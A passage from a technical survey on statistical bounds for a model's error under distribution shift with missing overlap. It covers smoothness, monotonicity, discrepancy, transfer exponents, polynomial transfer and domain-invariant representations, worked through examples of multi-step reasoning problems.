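They fit an estimate μ̂ to the supported visitors, then find the lowest possible second part with a linear program, which minimizes a weighted sum under linear constraints. Each visitor i gets a possible average outcome tᵢ:

minimize (1/n) Σ e(xᵢ) tᵢ, over visitors with b(xᵢ) = 0, subject to

- tᵢ = μ̂(xᵢ) for every visitor with b(xᵢ) > 0
- |tᵢ − tⱼ| ≤ L · d(xᵢ, xⱼ) for every pair of visitors

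The program has a closed-form solution. For each unsupported visitor, the lower limit tᵢ is the largest value of μ̂(xⱼ) − L · d(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all supported visitors j. The upper limit is the smallest value of μ̂(xⱼ) + L · d(xᵢ, xⱼ). If outcomes must lie between 0 and 1, the limits are restricted to that range, and for very large L they become Manski's worst-case bounds.

The formula leaves out the constraints between pairs of unsupported visitors because they never tighten the result. Suppose A is supported, while B and C are not. A gives B a lower limit of μ̂(A) − L · d(A, B). Adding the constraint between B and C gives C a lower limit of μ̂(A) − L · d(A, B) − L · d(B, C). But the distance from A to C is never greater than the distance through B, so the limit C gets directly from A is at least as tight. For n visitors, the formula takes on the order of n² operations, while a general solver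 could need on the order of n⁵.

### Two tests with known answers

Khan and colleagues tested the bounds on real data from which they had removed overlap. The first test used 1,299 examples from the Yeast dataset, each with eight measurements and one of four class labels. A policy guesses the label and scores 1 if it is right. The new policy draws its guess from the probabilities given by a logistic regression. The old policy does the same but sets probabilities below 0.05 to zero, so it never makes some of the guesses the new policy makes.

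The table shows how often the interval, extended by 0.01 at each end, contained the true value of the new policy.

| L | 1,000 samples | 5,000 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 59.7% | 85.9% | 9.5% |
| 3 | 64.6% | 89.7% | 96.9% |
| 5 | 70.6% | 93.1% | 98.4% |
| No limit | 75.0% | 95.6% | 99.2% |

Even the intervals without a smoothness assumption missed the true value in a quarter of the small samples, because they don't account for sampling error. At L = 1, the larger samples produced no interval. The fitted estimate changed faster than L allows between supported examples, so no solution satisfied the constraints. Data from the supported region can thus show that L is too small.

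Khan and colleagues consider L = 4 and L = 5 plausible because the intervals with these limits did nearly as well as those with no limit. This is weak evidence of smoothness, since L = 5 allows any difference in outcome between two examples that differ by 0.2 in one measurement.

The second test used one hour of click data from the Yahoo front page. The old policy showed a random article from the whole pool to users who scored above 0.5 on one feature, and a random article from a more promising half of the pool to everyone else. The new policies lowered the cutoff, so some users would see articles that the old policy never showed them.

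| New cutoff | Data points without overlap | Reduction in interval width at L = 1, compared with Manski's bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 4.3% | 91.5% |
| 0.35 | 7.0% | 83.7% |
| 0.30 | 10.8% | 79.1% |
| 0.25 | 16.8% | 73.5% |

Yahoo originally chose articles at random for everyone, so Khan and colleagues could estimate the true click rates. Predictions from the fitted estimate alone were too high. For larger values of L, the intervals consistently overlapped the 95% confidence intervals for the true rates. But the extrapolation was short, since the unsupported users were at most 0.25 below the old cutoff on a feature that runs from 0 to 1.

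### The bound for problems that take k steps

For a fixed model, P corresponds to the old policy, Q to the new one, and the expected loss to the average outcome. Let r(k) be the model's error rate on problems with k steps, and measure distance by the difference in steps. If the error rate changes by at most 5 percentage points per step, the 2% error at four steps gives these limits:

| Steps | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
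|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest error rate | 7% | 12% | 17% | 22% |
| Lowest error rate | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each length makes up 1/8 of the target, and the short problems contribute 1%. The target risk is therefore at most 1% + 1/8 × (7% + 12% + 17% + 22%) = 8.25%, instead of 51%. The lower bound is still 1%.

### Adding monotonicity

Suppose the developer also assumes that the error rate never falls as problems get longer. The error rate is then at least 2% at every long length, so the target risk lies between 2% and 8.25%. Monotonicity doesn't lower the upper bound. Without the limit of 5 points per step, the range would be 2% to 51%, so monotonicity alone doesn't help a developer who wants to promise a low error rate.

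Monotonicity becomes more useful once experts have labeled some of the longest problems. If the error rate at eight steps is 20%, monotonicity keeps the rate at five to seven steps between 2% and 20%, and the target risk between 4.25% and 11%. With the limit of 5 points per step instead, the target risk is between 7.25% and 8%, because to reach 20% the error rate has to rise almost as fast as the limit allows. An error rate above 22% at eight steps would show that the limit is wrong.

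Khan and colleagues show that combining smoothness and monotonicity can invalidate their closed-form solution when problems have more than one feature. Suppose difficulty depends on the number of steps and the number of digits, and the error rate is 30% on supported problems with four steps and three digits. Monotonicity implies an error rate of at least 30% on problems with seven steps and three digits. Problems with seven steps and two digits are one unit away from those, so if the error rate can change by at most 5 points per unit, it is at least 25% on them. Comparing them directly with the supported problems, which are √10 units away, gives a lower bound of only 14%. Because unsupported problems now constrain one another, the developer has to solve the program numerically.

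### Why easy problems do not determine L

In the k-step example, the error rate is 2% at every length from 1 to 4, which is consistent with any L, including zero. *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (Pfister and Bühlmann, 2024) proposes assuming that slopes outside the support are no more extreme than those inside it, which would let the data determine the limits. All the slopes inside are zero here, so the error rate would stay at 2% and the target risk would be exactly 2%. If the error rates at one to four steps were 1%, 1%, 2% and 4%, the slopes would range from 0 to 2 points per step, and the target risk would lie between 3% and 5.5%.

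This assumption is doubtful for a trained model. Training reduced the model's errors at the lengths that had labels, so the error rate may start to rise exactly where the labels stop. In a medical study, by contrast, how patients respond to a drug doesn't depend on which patients the researchers observed.

The extreme case is a model with a hard limit on length. If it can track only four intermediate results, it may solve 98% of four-step problems and no five-step problems. Allowing such a jump requires L = 98, which makes the bound 51% again. A model that learned to double would fail just as abruptly on the circle problem.

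### Distance and averages

The bound also depends on how the developer measures distance. The sum of nine 2s looks much easier than the restaurant bill that has to be worked backwards, but it is further from the training problems when distance is counted in steps. The limit is therefore 22% for problems of the sum's length and only 12% for problems of the bill's length. Khan and colleagues advise using knowledge of the subject to choose the features and the distance. A developer could add a feature for working backwards, but would then have to decide how many extra steps it is worth.

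More features also make the bound harder to estimate. With d features and n data points, the mean squared error of the best possible estimate of the bound shrinks roughly as n^(−2/(d+2)). Halving that error takes about 2.8 times as much data with one feature, but about 2,000 times as much with 20.

The assumption can hold for average error rates without holding for single problems. If a model always gives the same answer to the same problem, its loss on each problem is either 0 or 1, so a limit of 5 points per step would require every solved problem to be at least 20 steps away from every failed one. But at every short length the model solves 98% of problems and fails on 2%, so the limit can apply only to averages. An average error of at most 7% at five steps still allows the model to fail every time on a type of problem that makes up 7% of problems at that length, and a user who submits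 only that type would get only wrong answers.

The average error rate can also jump because the mix of problems changes. Suppose the model gets every sum right and 20% of bills wrong, whatever their length. If bills make up 10% of four-step problems and 90% of five-step problems, the error rate rises from 2% to 18%. Monotonicity can fail for the same reason, since the error rate falls again if most of the longest problems are simple sums.

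### Reporting the bound for a range of L

Armstrong and Kolesár (2017), in *Finite-Sample Optimal Estimation and Inference on Average Treatment Effects Under Unconfoundedness*, conclude that researchers have to set the smoothness limit in advance, and recommend reporting results for several values. For the k-step example, such a report would look like this:

| L, in points per step | Highest error rate at k = 5 | Highest error rate at k = 8 | Highest target risk |
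|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 3% | 6% | 3.25% |
| 2.4 | 4.4% | 11.6% | 5% |
| 5 | 7% | 22% | 8.25% |
| 10 | 12% | 42% | 14.5% |
| 20 | 22% | 82% | 27% |
| 50 | 52% | 100% | 45% |
| 98 | 100% | 100% | 51% |

A promise of at most 5% requires L to be no more than 2.4, so a reader who finds that too optimistic can reject the promise. Measurements on similar tasks that have labels for hard problems could inform that judgment. According to the survey *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026), a range is the correct form of answer when support is missing and should not be taken as a sign of a weak method.

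Ma, Huang and Namkoong (2025), in *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap*, raise L until a study's conclusion no longer holds, then compare that value with the slopes between people in the region with overlap. They note that the bounds of Khan and colleagues rely on an accurate fitted estimate in that region. Their own intervals for the region without overlap allow for both noise in the outcomes and the worst smooth function. To test the approach, they simulated poor overlap among 539 people from a randomized trial of bonuses for unemployed people who found work. The usual trimmed estimate missed the known effect as overlap got worse. Their interval for the excluded people contained the true effect when they set L from the 80th percentile of the observed slopes.

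In *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations*, Koo, Stuart and colleagues (2026) call such slopes "a benchmark rather than an estimate", because the slopes cannot confirm what happens beyond the data. They studied how lower pesticide exposure would affect high blood pressure among 259 mothers in California. Exposures to different pesticides were strongly correlated, so reducing neonicotinoids alone by 5% moved a quarter of the women outside the region with adequate data. The standard method found a protective effect for every reduction up to 20%. With L set at 15 percentage points per standard deviation, close to the observed slopes, the intervals included zero effect for all reductions of 5% or more.

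In their simulations, Koo and colleagues also tested values of L that were too low. Their 95% intervals still contained the true value 97% of the time at half the correct L, and 93% at a quarter. The intervals had some slack because the simulated outcomes changed more slowly than L allowed in some places. A developer can't count on that slack if the model fails abruptly at five steps.

Other recent work does not assume a smoothness limit. *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (2025) adds confidence intervals to ranges that, like Manski's, widen in proportion to the unsupported share. *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (2026) compares policies for choosing software tools. It finds that the data can determine the difference between two policies' values without determining either value, as with two models that rarely disagree.

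## Bounds that depend on the class of rules rather than the density ratio

A developer can make an assumption about which rules the model might have learned and which might give the correct answers, instead of assuming a limit on how fast the error rate can change. If any two of these rules that differ on long problems also differ on short ones, good performance on short problems limits the error on long ones, even without overlap.

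Hanneke and Kpotufe give a geometric example. The training points lie on a circle, and the target points lie on a larger circle with the same centre, so the supports are disjoint. Each rule is a straight line through the centre, with the answer 1 on one side and 0 on the other. Any two rules disagree over the same angles at every distance from the centre, so they disagree on the same share of both circles. If one rule is always correct, a rule that is wrong on 2% of the small circle is also wrong on 2% of the large one.

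### The discrepancy bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a general bound of this kind for yes-or-no questions. Let H be the class of rules the learner may choose from. The bound uses two quantities:

- The discrepancy, disc, is the largest value of |P(h ≠ h′) − Q(h ≠ h′)| over all pairs of rules h and h′ in H. Here P(h ≠ h′) is the share of source problems on which the two rules disagree.
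- The joint error, J, is the smallest value of R_P(h) + R_Q(h) over all single rules h in H.

For every rule h in H,

R_Q(h) ≤ R_P(h) + disc + J

To prove it, let h* be the rule with the smallest sum of errors. Then

(1) R_Q(h) ≤ R_Q(h*) + Q(h ≠ h*)

(2) ≤ R_Q(h*) + P(h ≠ h*) + disc

(3) ≤ R_Q(h*) + R_P(h*) + R_P(h) + disc

(4) = R_P(h) + disc + J

Lines 1 and 3 use the triangle inequality for errors. In line 1, if h is wrong, then either h* is also wrong or the two rules disagree. In line 3, if the rules disagree, at least one of them is wrong. Line 2 follows from the definition of the discrepancy.

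The proof never divides by P(x), so it does not require overlap. It doesn't require covariate shift either, because J increases if no rule can fit both the source and target answers. Of the two assumptions in the impossibility theorems, similar inputs correspond to a small disc, and a good joint rule corresponds to a small J.

### The bound for problems that take k steps

Suppose the k-step problems are yes-or-no questions, and H contains both the trained model and a rule that gives the same answers up to k = 4 and the opposite answers beyond it. The two rules agree on the source but disagree on half of the target, so the discrepancy is 1/2. Even if H also contains the correct rule, which makes J zero, the bound is 2% + 50% = 52%. This is slightly worse than assuming full loss on long problems, because the discrepancy bound adds the whole source risk instead of weighting it by the target's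 share of short problems.

The bound can be much tighter for a class whose rules ignore length. Suppose every problem ends with "double the result and add c" and asks whether the final number is even. The answer depends only on whether c is even. Let H contain all rules that depend only on c, and suppose each value of c is equally common at every length. Any two rules in H then disagree on the same share of P and Q, so the discrepancy is zero. J is also zero because the correct rule is in H. If the model is wrong about one value of c that occurs in 2% of problems, the bound limits its target risk to 2%, even though training included no long problems.

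Suppose that long problems end with "triple the result and add c" instead. The answer then also depends on whether the previous result was even. If odd and even results are equally common for each c, every rule in H is wrong on half of the long problems. The discrepancy is still zero, but J is 25% and the bound is 27%. The model's actual target risk is 26%.

The easy labels are identical in both versions, so they don't determine whether J is 0% or 25%. Anyone who knows arithmetic could spot the problem from the word "triple", but the discrepancy doesn't depend on that knowledge. Enlarging the class doesn't solve the problem either, because adding rules can lower J but can also raise the discrepancy, which reaches 1/2 once the class includes a rule that flips its answers on long problems.

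### Estimating the terms

A developer can estimate the discrepancy from unlabeled problems if the class is not too complex. The usual measure of complexity is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which the class can assign every possible combination of answers. With m unlabeled problems from each distribution and a class of VC dimension d, Ben-David and colleagues add a term for sampling error:

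4 · √((2d · ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m)

For d = 10 and 95% confidence, this term is 57 percentage points with 10,000 problems from each distribution and about 7 points with a million.

Even when the distance is estimated accurately, the bound can be far too pessimistic. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, proved an earlier version of the bound, using a similar distance that ranges from 0 to 2. They trained a program to label parts of speech in financial news and tested it on biomedical abstracts. A linear classifier could separate the two kinds of text so well that the estimated distance was 1.80. A distance that large makes the bound useless, yet the program mislabeled only about 25% of the biomedical words.

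Estimating J requires labels for hard problems. Redko and colleagues note that this family of bounds contains a term that cannot be estimated without such labels. A developer who has them can measure the model's error directly, so they have much less need for the bound.

Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that some rule in the class can match the correct rule on the source even when every rule in the class is far from it on the target. They believe this does not happen in realistic tasks if the class is rich enough, because the correct rule is usually about equally simple on the source and the target. That is plausible for part-of-speech tagging, since nouns work in much the same way in newspapers and medical abstracts. It is less clear for long reasoning problems, which may need a method that short ones do not.

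### A bound for polynomials

The discrepancy is added to the source risk, so the bound stays high even when the source risk is zero. Kalavasis, Zadik and Zampetakis (2024), in *Transfer Learning Beyond Bounded Density Ratios*, instead proved a bound that multiplies the source error. It applies to numerical answers and squared error. The correct rule f* and the model f must both be polynomials of degree at most d in continuous inputs. The target must be log-concave, which means that the logarithm of its density is a concave function, as it is for a normal distribution or a uniform distribution on an interval. Then

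E_Q[(f − f*)²] ≤ C_d · B^(2d) · E_P[(f − f*)²]

where C_d depends only on the degree and B is the largest value of P(x)/Q(x).

B is based on the inverse of the importance weight, so it measures how much more common an input is in training than in use. It is finite when the target covers the source with enough density, even if the source misses much of the target. For example, if the source P is uniform on [0, 1] and the target Q is uniform on [0, 2], the importance weight is infinite on half of the target, but B is 2.

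The proof relies on the fact that a polynomial can't be close to zero on a large part of a log-concave distribution unless it is small on average:

1. The squared error (f − f*)² is a polynomial of degree at most 2d. Under Q, the probability that it is far below its own average is therefore small.
2. No event is more than B times as likely under P as under Q, so this probability is also limited under P.
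3. For a low enough threshold, the squared error exceeds the threshold on at least half of the source.
4. The source error is then at least half the threshold. Since the threshold is a fixed fraction of the target error, a small source error implies a small target error.

For disjoint supports, Kalavasis and colleagues introduce a third distribution μ, which is log-concave and covers both P and Q. The factor B^(2d) becomes

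(largest value of Q/μ) · (largest value of P/μ)^(2d)

If P is uniform on [0, 1] and Q on [1, 2], μ can be uniform on [0, 2]. Both ratios are then 2, so for straight lines the factor is 2 · 2² = 8, times a constant the theorem does not specify.

### The exact factor for straight lines

For straight lines, one can calculate the exact limit. The difference between two straight lines is another straight line, so the model's error at x has the form a + bx. Let u = a + b/2 be the average error on [0, 1]. On [1, 2], the average is u + b. The variance of the error is b²/12 on both intervals, so

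E_P[(f − f*)²] = u² + b²/12

E_Q[(f − f*)²] = (u + b)² + b²/12

The largest possible ratio of the target error to the source error is the larger solution of t² − 14t + 1 = 0, which is 7 + 4√3, or about 13.9. The worst case is an error that crosses zero at about x = 0.42, which keeps it small on the source, and grows steadily beyond that point. A similar calculation gives the limits for higher degrees. The last column shows the square root of the limit, which applies to the root mean squared error.

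| Degree of the polynomials | Largest increase in mean squared error | Largest increase in root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.9 times | 3.7 times |
| 2 | 254 times | 16 times |
| 3 | about 5,900 times | 77 times |

A cubic model with a root mean squared error of 0.001 on the source can have an error of up to 0.077 on the target.

The developer also has to know a correct limit on the degree. The four counts 2, 4, 8 and 16 determine a single cubic formula, which predicts 30 for five steps. This prediction is wrong for both the circle, where a polynomial of degree 4 gives the number of regions, and the folded paper, where no polynomial gives the number of layers. In the theorem, two different polynomials cannot agree on all the training inputs because the inputs have a continuous density, but two different polynomials of degree 4 can agree on only four training lengths.

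### A feature that never changes in training

Low degree is not enough to bound the target error when the inputs consist of yes-or-no features. Suppose each feature is −1 or 1, and every combination is equally common in the target. In training, the first feature x₁ is always −1. Kalavasis and colleagues consider the function x₁ + 1, which is always 0 in training but equals 2 half the time in the target, so its average there is 1. If this function is the model's error, the source error is zero, and no finite multiple of it can bound the target error.

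The function has degree 1, so it is as simple as any of the straight lines above. For problems that take k steps, x₁ could record whether k > 4. A model that adds 2 to the correct answer whenever k > 4 would make no mistakes in training.

Kalavasis and colleagues exclude this case by limiting each feature's influence on the error, which is roughly how much the error varies when that feature changes and the others stay the same. If every feature's influence is small compared with the share of inputs that training covers, a bound similar to the continuous one holds. But a developer can't measure the influence of a feature that never changes in the labeled data.

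They apply this result to a simple neural network that learns a linear rule while one feature stays fixed. Early in training, the error depends on many features, so the bound holds. Later, the network fits the training data perfectly but hardly uses the fixed feature, because a constant fits the training answers equally well. The remaining error comes mostly from that feature, and the bound no longer applies. Stopping early does not guarantee accuracy, because the source error is still large while the bound holds.

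### Polynomials and neural networks outside the training region

Kalavasis and colleagues also compared a degree-20 polynomial with a six-layer neural network of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Both models learned the function sin(2πx) · sin(2πy) from points with x between 0 and 1 and y between −1 and 1. They then plotted the models' predictions on a larger square, with x and y both between −5 and 5. Both models fitted the training region, but only the polynomial continued the pattern for some distance beyond it. A second test with a slightly different function had the same result.

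The theorem gives no useful bound in this experiment. The target region is 50 times as large as the training region, so for degree 20 the factor B^(2d) is 50⁴⁰, or about 10⁶⁸. The polynomial's success probably has more to do with how well it can approximate this smooth function. Kalavasis and colleagues leave open whether ReLU networks fail because of their structure or because of something else in the experiment.

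They also note that no similar inequality holds in general for yes-or-no answers. If the correct rule is a cutoff on a line and all the training points lie above it, every label is 1. Any lower cutoff, even one far below the correct value, then fits the labels equally well.

### Transfer exponents

Hanneke and Kpotufe's transfer exponent ρ and its constant C bound every rule's excess error on the target in terms of its excess error on the source. In the two-circle example, ρ = 1 and C = 1 even though the supports are disjoint.

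The exponent can give a much tighter bound than the discrepancy. In another of their examples, the rules are cutoffs on a line, the source is uniform on [0, 2], the target is uniform on [0, 1], and the correct cutoff is 1/2. The cutoffs 0 and 1 disagree on the whole target but on only half of the source, so the discrepancy is 1/2. Every rule's target error is at most twice its source error, so ρ = 1 and C = 2. A source error of 1% therefore guarantees a target error of at most 2%, while the discrepancy bound gives 51%.

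The exponent can be below 1, in which case source labels reduce the target error faster than target labels would. This can happen if the source has more problems close to the correct cutoff or less noisy labels. Easy problems often have more reliable labels, but that helps only if the problems also distinguish between the rules that matter for hard problems.

A finite exponent implies that the best rule for the source is also the best for the target. Hanneke and Kpotufe's learning rates also require a noise condition, which limits how often a rule with nearly the same error as the best one can disagree with it. Kalavasis and colleagues object that using the exponent means assuming transfer is possible without showing when it is. Their own theorem uses properties of polynomials to prove that transfer is possible.

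Kpotufe and Martinet had earlier defined an exponent that does not depend on a class of rules. It compares the probability of small neighbourhoods around each target input. For some constant C, every target input x and every radius r must satisfy

P(within r of x) ≥ C · r^γ · Q(within r of x)

with distances scaled so that the largest is 1. If the target is a line across a square that the source fills evenly, the density ratio does not exist, because the line has probability zero under P. But γ is 1, because the source has points close to every point on the line. In the opposite direction, with a line as the source and a square as the target, γ is infinite. The same is true whenever part of the target lies outside the source's support, because a small enough neighbourhood there contains no source points. This exponent therefore extends the theory to some infinite density ratios, but not to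 problems that are absent from training.

### Checking whether the easy labels settle the hard answers

Hanneke and Kpotufe turned their theory into a procedure for deciding whether to buy more source labels or target labels. Part of it is a test that uses only source labels and unlabeled target problems:

1. Fit a rule to the source labels.
2. Find all the other rules in the class that fit those labels about as well.
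3. Measure the largest share of target problems on which any of them disagrees with the fitted rule.

If this share is at most a quarter of the excess error the developer will accept, the procedure stops and returns the fitted rule. If the class contains a rule that flips its answers after four steps, the share stays at about 1/2 however many easy labels the developer collects. If the rules depend only on c, and the values of c are equally common at every length, the share falls towards zero as the developer collects more labels.

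The test assumes that the best rule for short problems is also the best for long ones. In the example where long problems triple the previous result, a rule that uses only c would pass the test, because all the rules that fit the short problems agree with it. That rule would be wrong on half of the long problems.

### What a bound for reasoning problems would require

To use any of these bounds for reasoning problems, a developer has to choose a class of rules that contains both the trained model and a rule that is nearly correct on long problems. Rules in the class that differ on long problems must also differ on short ones, to a known extent.

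Suppose a model solves every problem by repeating the same operation k times. It makes a mistake in each step with probability q, independently of the other steps, and any mistake makes the final answer wrong. Its error rate on problems with k steps is then 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ, and all models of this kind satisfy

R_Q ≤ 1.8 · R_P

The factor of 1.8 is the average number of steps in the target, 4.5, divided by the average in training, 2.5. If the correct rule makes no mistakes, this factor gives a transfer exponent of 1 with C = 1.8. A source risk of 2% would then guarantee a target risk of at most 3.6%, instead of 51%.

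Measured error rates can contradict the assumption. A model of this kind with an average error of 2% on short problems would have error rates of about 0.8%, 1.6%, 2.4% and 3.2% at one to four steps. The model in the k-step example has an error rate of 2% at all four lengths, so it doesn't satisfy the assumption. But a model with the expected pattern could still be unable to solve problems with more than four steps, and ruling that out requires labels for hard problems or knowledge of how the model computes its answers.

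## Overlap in learned representations and in raw inputs

If long problems only repeat the operations of short ones, a developer may think that training on the short ones also covered the long ones. Whether it did depends on how the developer describes a problem.

If problems are described by their full text, a training set of a million problems contains almost none of the texts people will submit. A 40-word problem with just two plausible choices for each word has 2⁴⁰ versions, about a trillion. Nobody can estimate the probability of a single text either. A developer who claims that training covers the target is therefore describing problems by something shorter, such as the number of steps, the topic or the operations.

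Overlap in the full text implies overlap in every summary of it, but the reverse isn't true. For example, the training data may include four-step problems and problems with currency conversions, but no four-step problems with a currency conversion.

### Why more detail makes overlap harder

A fuller description of each problem makes covariate shift more plausible, because it leaves out less that could affect the answer, but it also makes training and target problems easier to tell apart. D'Amour and colleagues describe the same tension in studies of treatments. Measuring more about each patient makes it more likely that researchers have accounted for whatever affects both treatment and outcome, but also makes it easier to predict who received the treatment.

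Small differences across many features can produce very large importance weights. Suppose problems have 100 independent yes-or-no features, and each is "yes" 50% of the time in training and 60% of the time in use. Every combination can occur in both, so overlap holds, but the largest importance weight is 1.2¹⁰⁰, or about 80 million. The mean squared weight is 1.04¹⁰⁰, or about 50, so 10,000 training problems give about as much information as 200 target problems.

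D'Amour and colleagues worked out what strict overlap requires when there are many features. They limit the density ratio on both sides, so that it stays between 1/W and W. For p features, the average difference between a feature's mean in the source and its mean in the target is then at most

(W − 1)/√W · √(V/p)

Here V is the largest variance of any weighted sum of the features, where the squared weights add up to 1. For independent features with variance 1, V is 1. In that case, with W = 9, the average difference can be up to 2.67 standard deviations for a single feature, but only 0.27 for 100 features and 0.027 for 10,000. A fixed limit on the ratio restricts how much all the features together can reveal about where a problem came from, so the average feature can reveal less as the number of features grows.

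Strong correlation between the features weakens this result. If word count, sentence count and numeral count all mostly reflect length, V grows with p, and the limit hardly shrinks.

If the source and target are both normal, two-sided strict overlap forces them to be identical even with one feature, because the ratio of two different normal densities approaches zero or infinity far from the centre. Importance weighting needs only the upper limit on Q/P, which allows a normal target that is narrower than the source. The means must still move closer together as features are added, because dropping the lower limit only changes the factor (W − 1)/√W to √(W − 1).

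Trimming doesn't solve the problem. If a classifier can tell source problems from target problems with 99% accuracy, at most 10% of the problems have a probability between 10% and 90% of coming from the target, so trimming to that range would discard at least nine problems in ten. D'Amour and colleagues see this loss as a reason to look for methods that change the features instead of the sample.

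### Creating overlap by dropping features

A representation φ maps each problem to features, and the prediction depends only on those features. A representation can create overlap by giving a supported problem and an unsupported one the same features. For example, a representation of the paper-folding problem might record the number of folds only up to four, and so represent every longer problem as a four-fold one.

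| Recorded folds | Actual folds | P | Q | w | Correct answers in training | Correct answers in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 to 8 | 1/4 | 5/8 | 5/2 | 16 | 16, 32, 64, 128 or 256 |

Overlap now holds, and the weights average 1, so their average no longer reveals the missing support. A model that learns the four training answers has zero source error and a weighted error estimate of zero, but its target risk is 50% because it answers 16 to every long problem.

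Covariate shift holds for the original problems but not for the recorded features. Write z for a feature value. The probability of an answer y given z is an average over all the problems that share those features:

Q(y | z) = Σ Q(x) · Pr(y | x) / Σ Q(x), with both sums over all x with φ(x) = z

The source has the same formula with P in place of Q. Each problem has the same answer under both, but the two averages can differ because P and Q weight the problems differently. Johansson and colleagues point out that the averages are sure to agree for every P and Q only if φ is invertible, meaning that no two problems have the same features. But an invertible φ cannot create overlap, because it keeps every unsupported problem separate from the supported ones.

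Dropping a feature is harmless if nothing of interest depends on it. *A First Course in Causal Inference* states a theorem for treatment effects that if average outcomes depend on the patient's characteristics only through some summary, researchers need overlap only in that summary. For a fixed model, the equivalent condition is that its expected loss depends only on φ(x). The 2% estimate for the k-step example ignores length, so it relies on this condition.

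D'Amour and colleagues show that if a summary contains everything that differs between P and Q, strict overlap in the summary implies strict overlap in the full description. In the k-step example, length is such a summary, so the example needs no other features. Real short and long problems probably also differ in vocabulary and topic.

### Two representations with the same training results

Many algorithms search for a representation automatically. They minimize

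source risk + λ · distance between the source features and the target features

where λ sets the importance of the distance. A domain-adversarial neural network, for example, trains a classifier to tell source features from target features, while adjusting the representation to make the classifier fail. Researchers call features with the same distribution in both places domain-invariant. They justify these methods by the discrepancy bound, because matching the features reduces the discrepancy. But as Johansson and colleagues point out, restricting predictions to those features can also increase the joint error J, which the algorithm cannot see.

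Their example of points in a square shows how badly this can go. As before, points in the upper half have the answer 1, the source covers the upper left and lower right quarters, and the target covers the other two. A representation may keep only one of the two coordinates. Each coordinate is uniform from −1 to 1 in both source and target, so its distribution matches exactly.

| Coordinate kept | Rule that fits the source | Source error | Distance between features | J | Target error |
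|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical | Answer 1 above zero | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Horizontal | Answer 1 below zero | 0% | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The published text gives the same threshold rule for both coordinates, but the horizontal rule fits the source only when reversed. The algorithm's objective is zero in both rows, so it doesn't favor the vertical coordinate. Importance weights don't help either, because every weight is 1 for both coordinates.

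The example even satisfies the generous assumption that some domain-invariant representation allows perfect predictions on both source and target. Johansson and colleagues conclude that this assumption is necessary for domain-invariant methods to be reliable, but isn't sufficient for any method.

### The information-loss term

Johansson and colleagues extended their threshold bound to representations by adding a third term:

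R_Q(f) ≤ weighted loss on the source features + M · D_ε + information loss

The first two terms are the same as before, except that the probabilities and weights now refer to features instead of problems. A developer can estimate both from source labels and unlabeled target problems. The information loss is

Σ Q(z) · (expected loss at z with target answers − expected loss at z with source answers)

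and estimating it requires target labels.

In the folding example, the weighted loss and the support sufficiency divergence D_ε are both zero after the representation merges the long problems with the four-fold ones. The information loss comes entirely from problems that the representation records as four folds. They make up 5/8 of the target, and the model gets four fifths of them wrong, so the loss is 5/8 × 4/5 = 50%. Without the merging, the bound is also 50%, but all of it comes from D_ε, which the developer can calculate, unlike the information loss.

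The information loss is zero if φ is invertible, or if the missing information matters equally for the source and the target. Johansson and colleagues conjecture that the loss is smaller for representations that are closer to invertible, provided the problem is smooth enough. They suggest encouraging invertibility by training the representation so that another network can reconstruct the input from it. But if the reconstruction includes the length, the representation would keep long problems separate from short ones, and the worst-case penalty for missing support would return.

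### Matching features of handwritten digits

Domain-invariant methods can still help without overlap. Johansson and colleagues discuss a standard test with MNIST as the source and MNIST-M, which places handwritten digits over colour photographs, as the target. The full-colour images have probability zero in the source, so α = 1. Earlier studies reported over 55% accuracy on MNIST-M with source labels alone, over 80% with source labels and unlabeled target images, and over 95% with target labels. Some features must therefore carry over from plain digits to digits on photographs.

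To see when matching does harm, Johansson and colleagues removed digits one at a time from the target and left the source unchanged. When both sets came from MNIST, the source covered the whole target, so plain training on the source should have worked well, but the domain-adversarial network got steadily worse as they removed more digits. With MNIST-M as the target, the network helped while few digits were missing, but once enough were removed it did no better than training on source labels alone.

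Suppose the ten digits are equally common in the source, and 0, 1 and 2 are missing from the target. If the feature distributions match exactly, then 30% of the target images must have features that belong to 0, 1 and 2 in the source. A model that classifies every source image correctly will therefore misclassify all of those target images.

The representations still contained the information needed to recognize the digits. When Johansson and colleagues kept the representation fixed and retrained only the final classifier on target labels, accuracy was almost as high as with full training on the target. The features were good enough, but training on source labels had produced the wrong rule for classifying digits from them.

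### When source and target answers differ

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, turned this kind of failure into a theorem for yes-or-no questions. If the features have the same distribution in source and target, any rule based on them says "yes" equally often in both. If the correct answer is "yes" more often in the target, the rule must make mistakes somewhere. Their bound is

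R_P(f) + R_Q(f) ≥ 1/2 · (d_answers − d_features)²

where d_answers is the distance between the correct answers in source and target, and d_features is the distance between the features. Both are Jensen–Shannon distances, which run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for disjoint ones. The bound applies when d_answers is at least as large as d_features.

Suppose "yes" is correct for 50% of source problems and 90% of target problems. With perfectly matched features, the theorem implies that the two error rates add up to at least 7.3%. The real minimum is higher. If the rule predicts "yes" for a share s of each set, with s between 50% and 90%, its error rate is at least s − 50% on the source and 90% − s on the target, so the two add up to at least 40%.

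In the folded-paper example, perfectly matching the source and target features would make a model that gets every short problem right get every long problem wrong. Such a model never answers more than 16 on the short problems, so with matched features it would never answer more than 16 on the long ones, whose answers are all larger. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls algorithms that combine invariant features with a low source error "fundamentally flawed" when the answer distributions differ.

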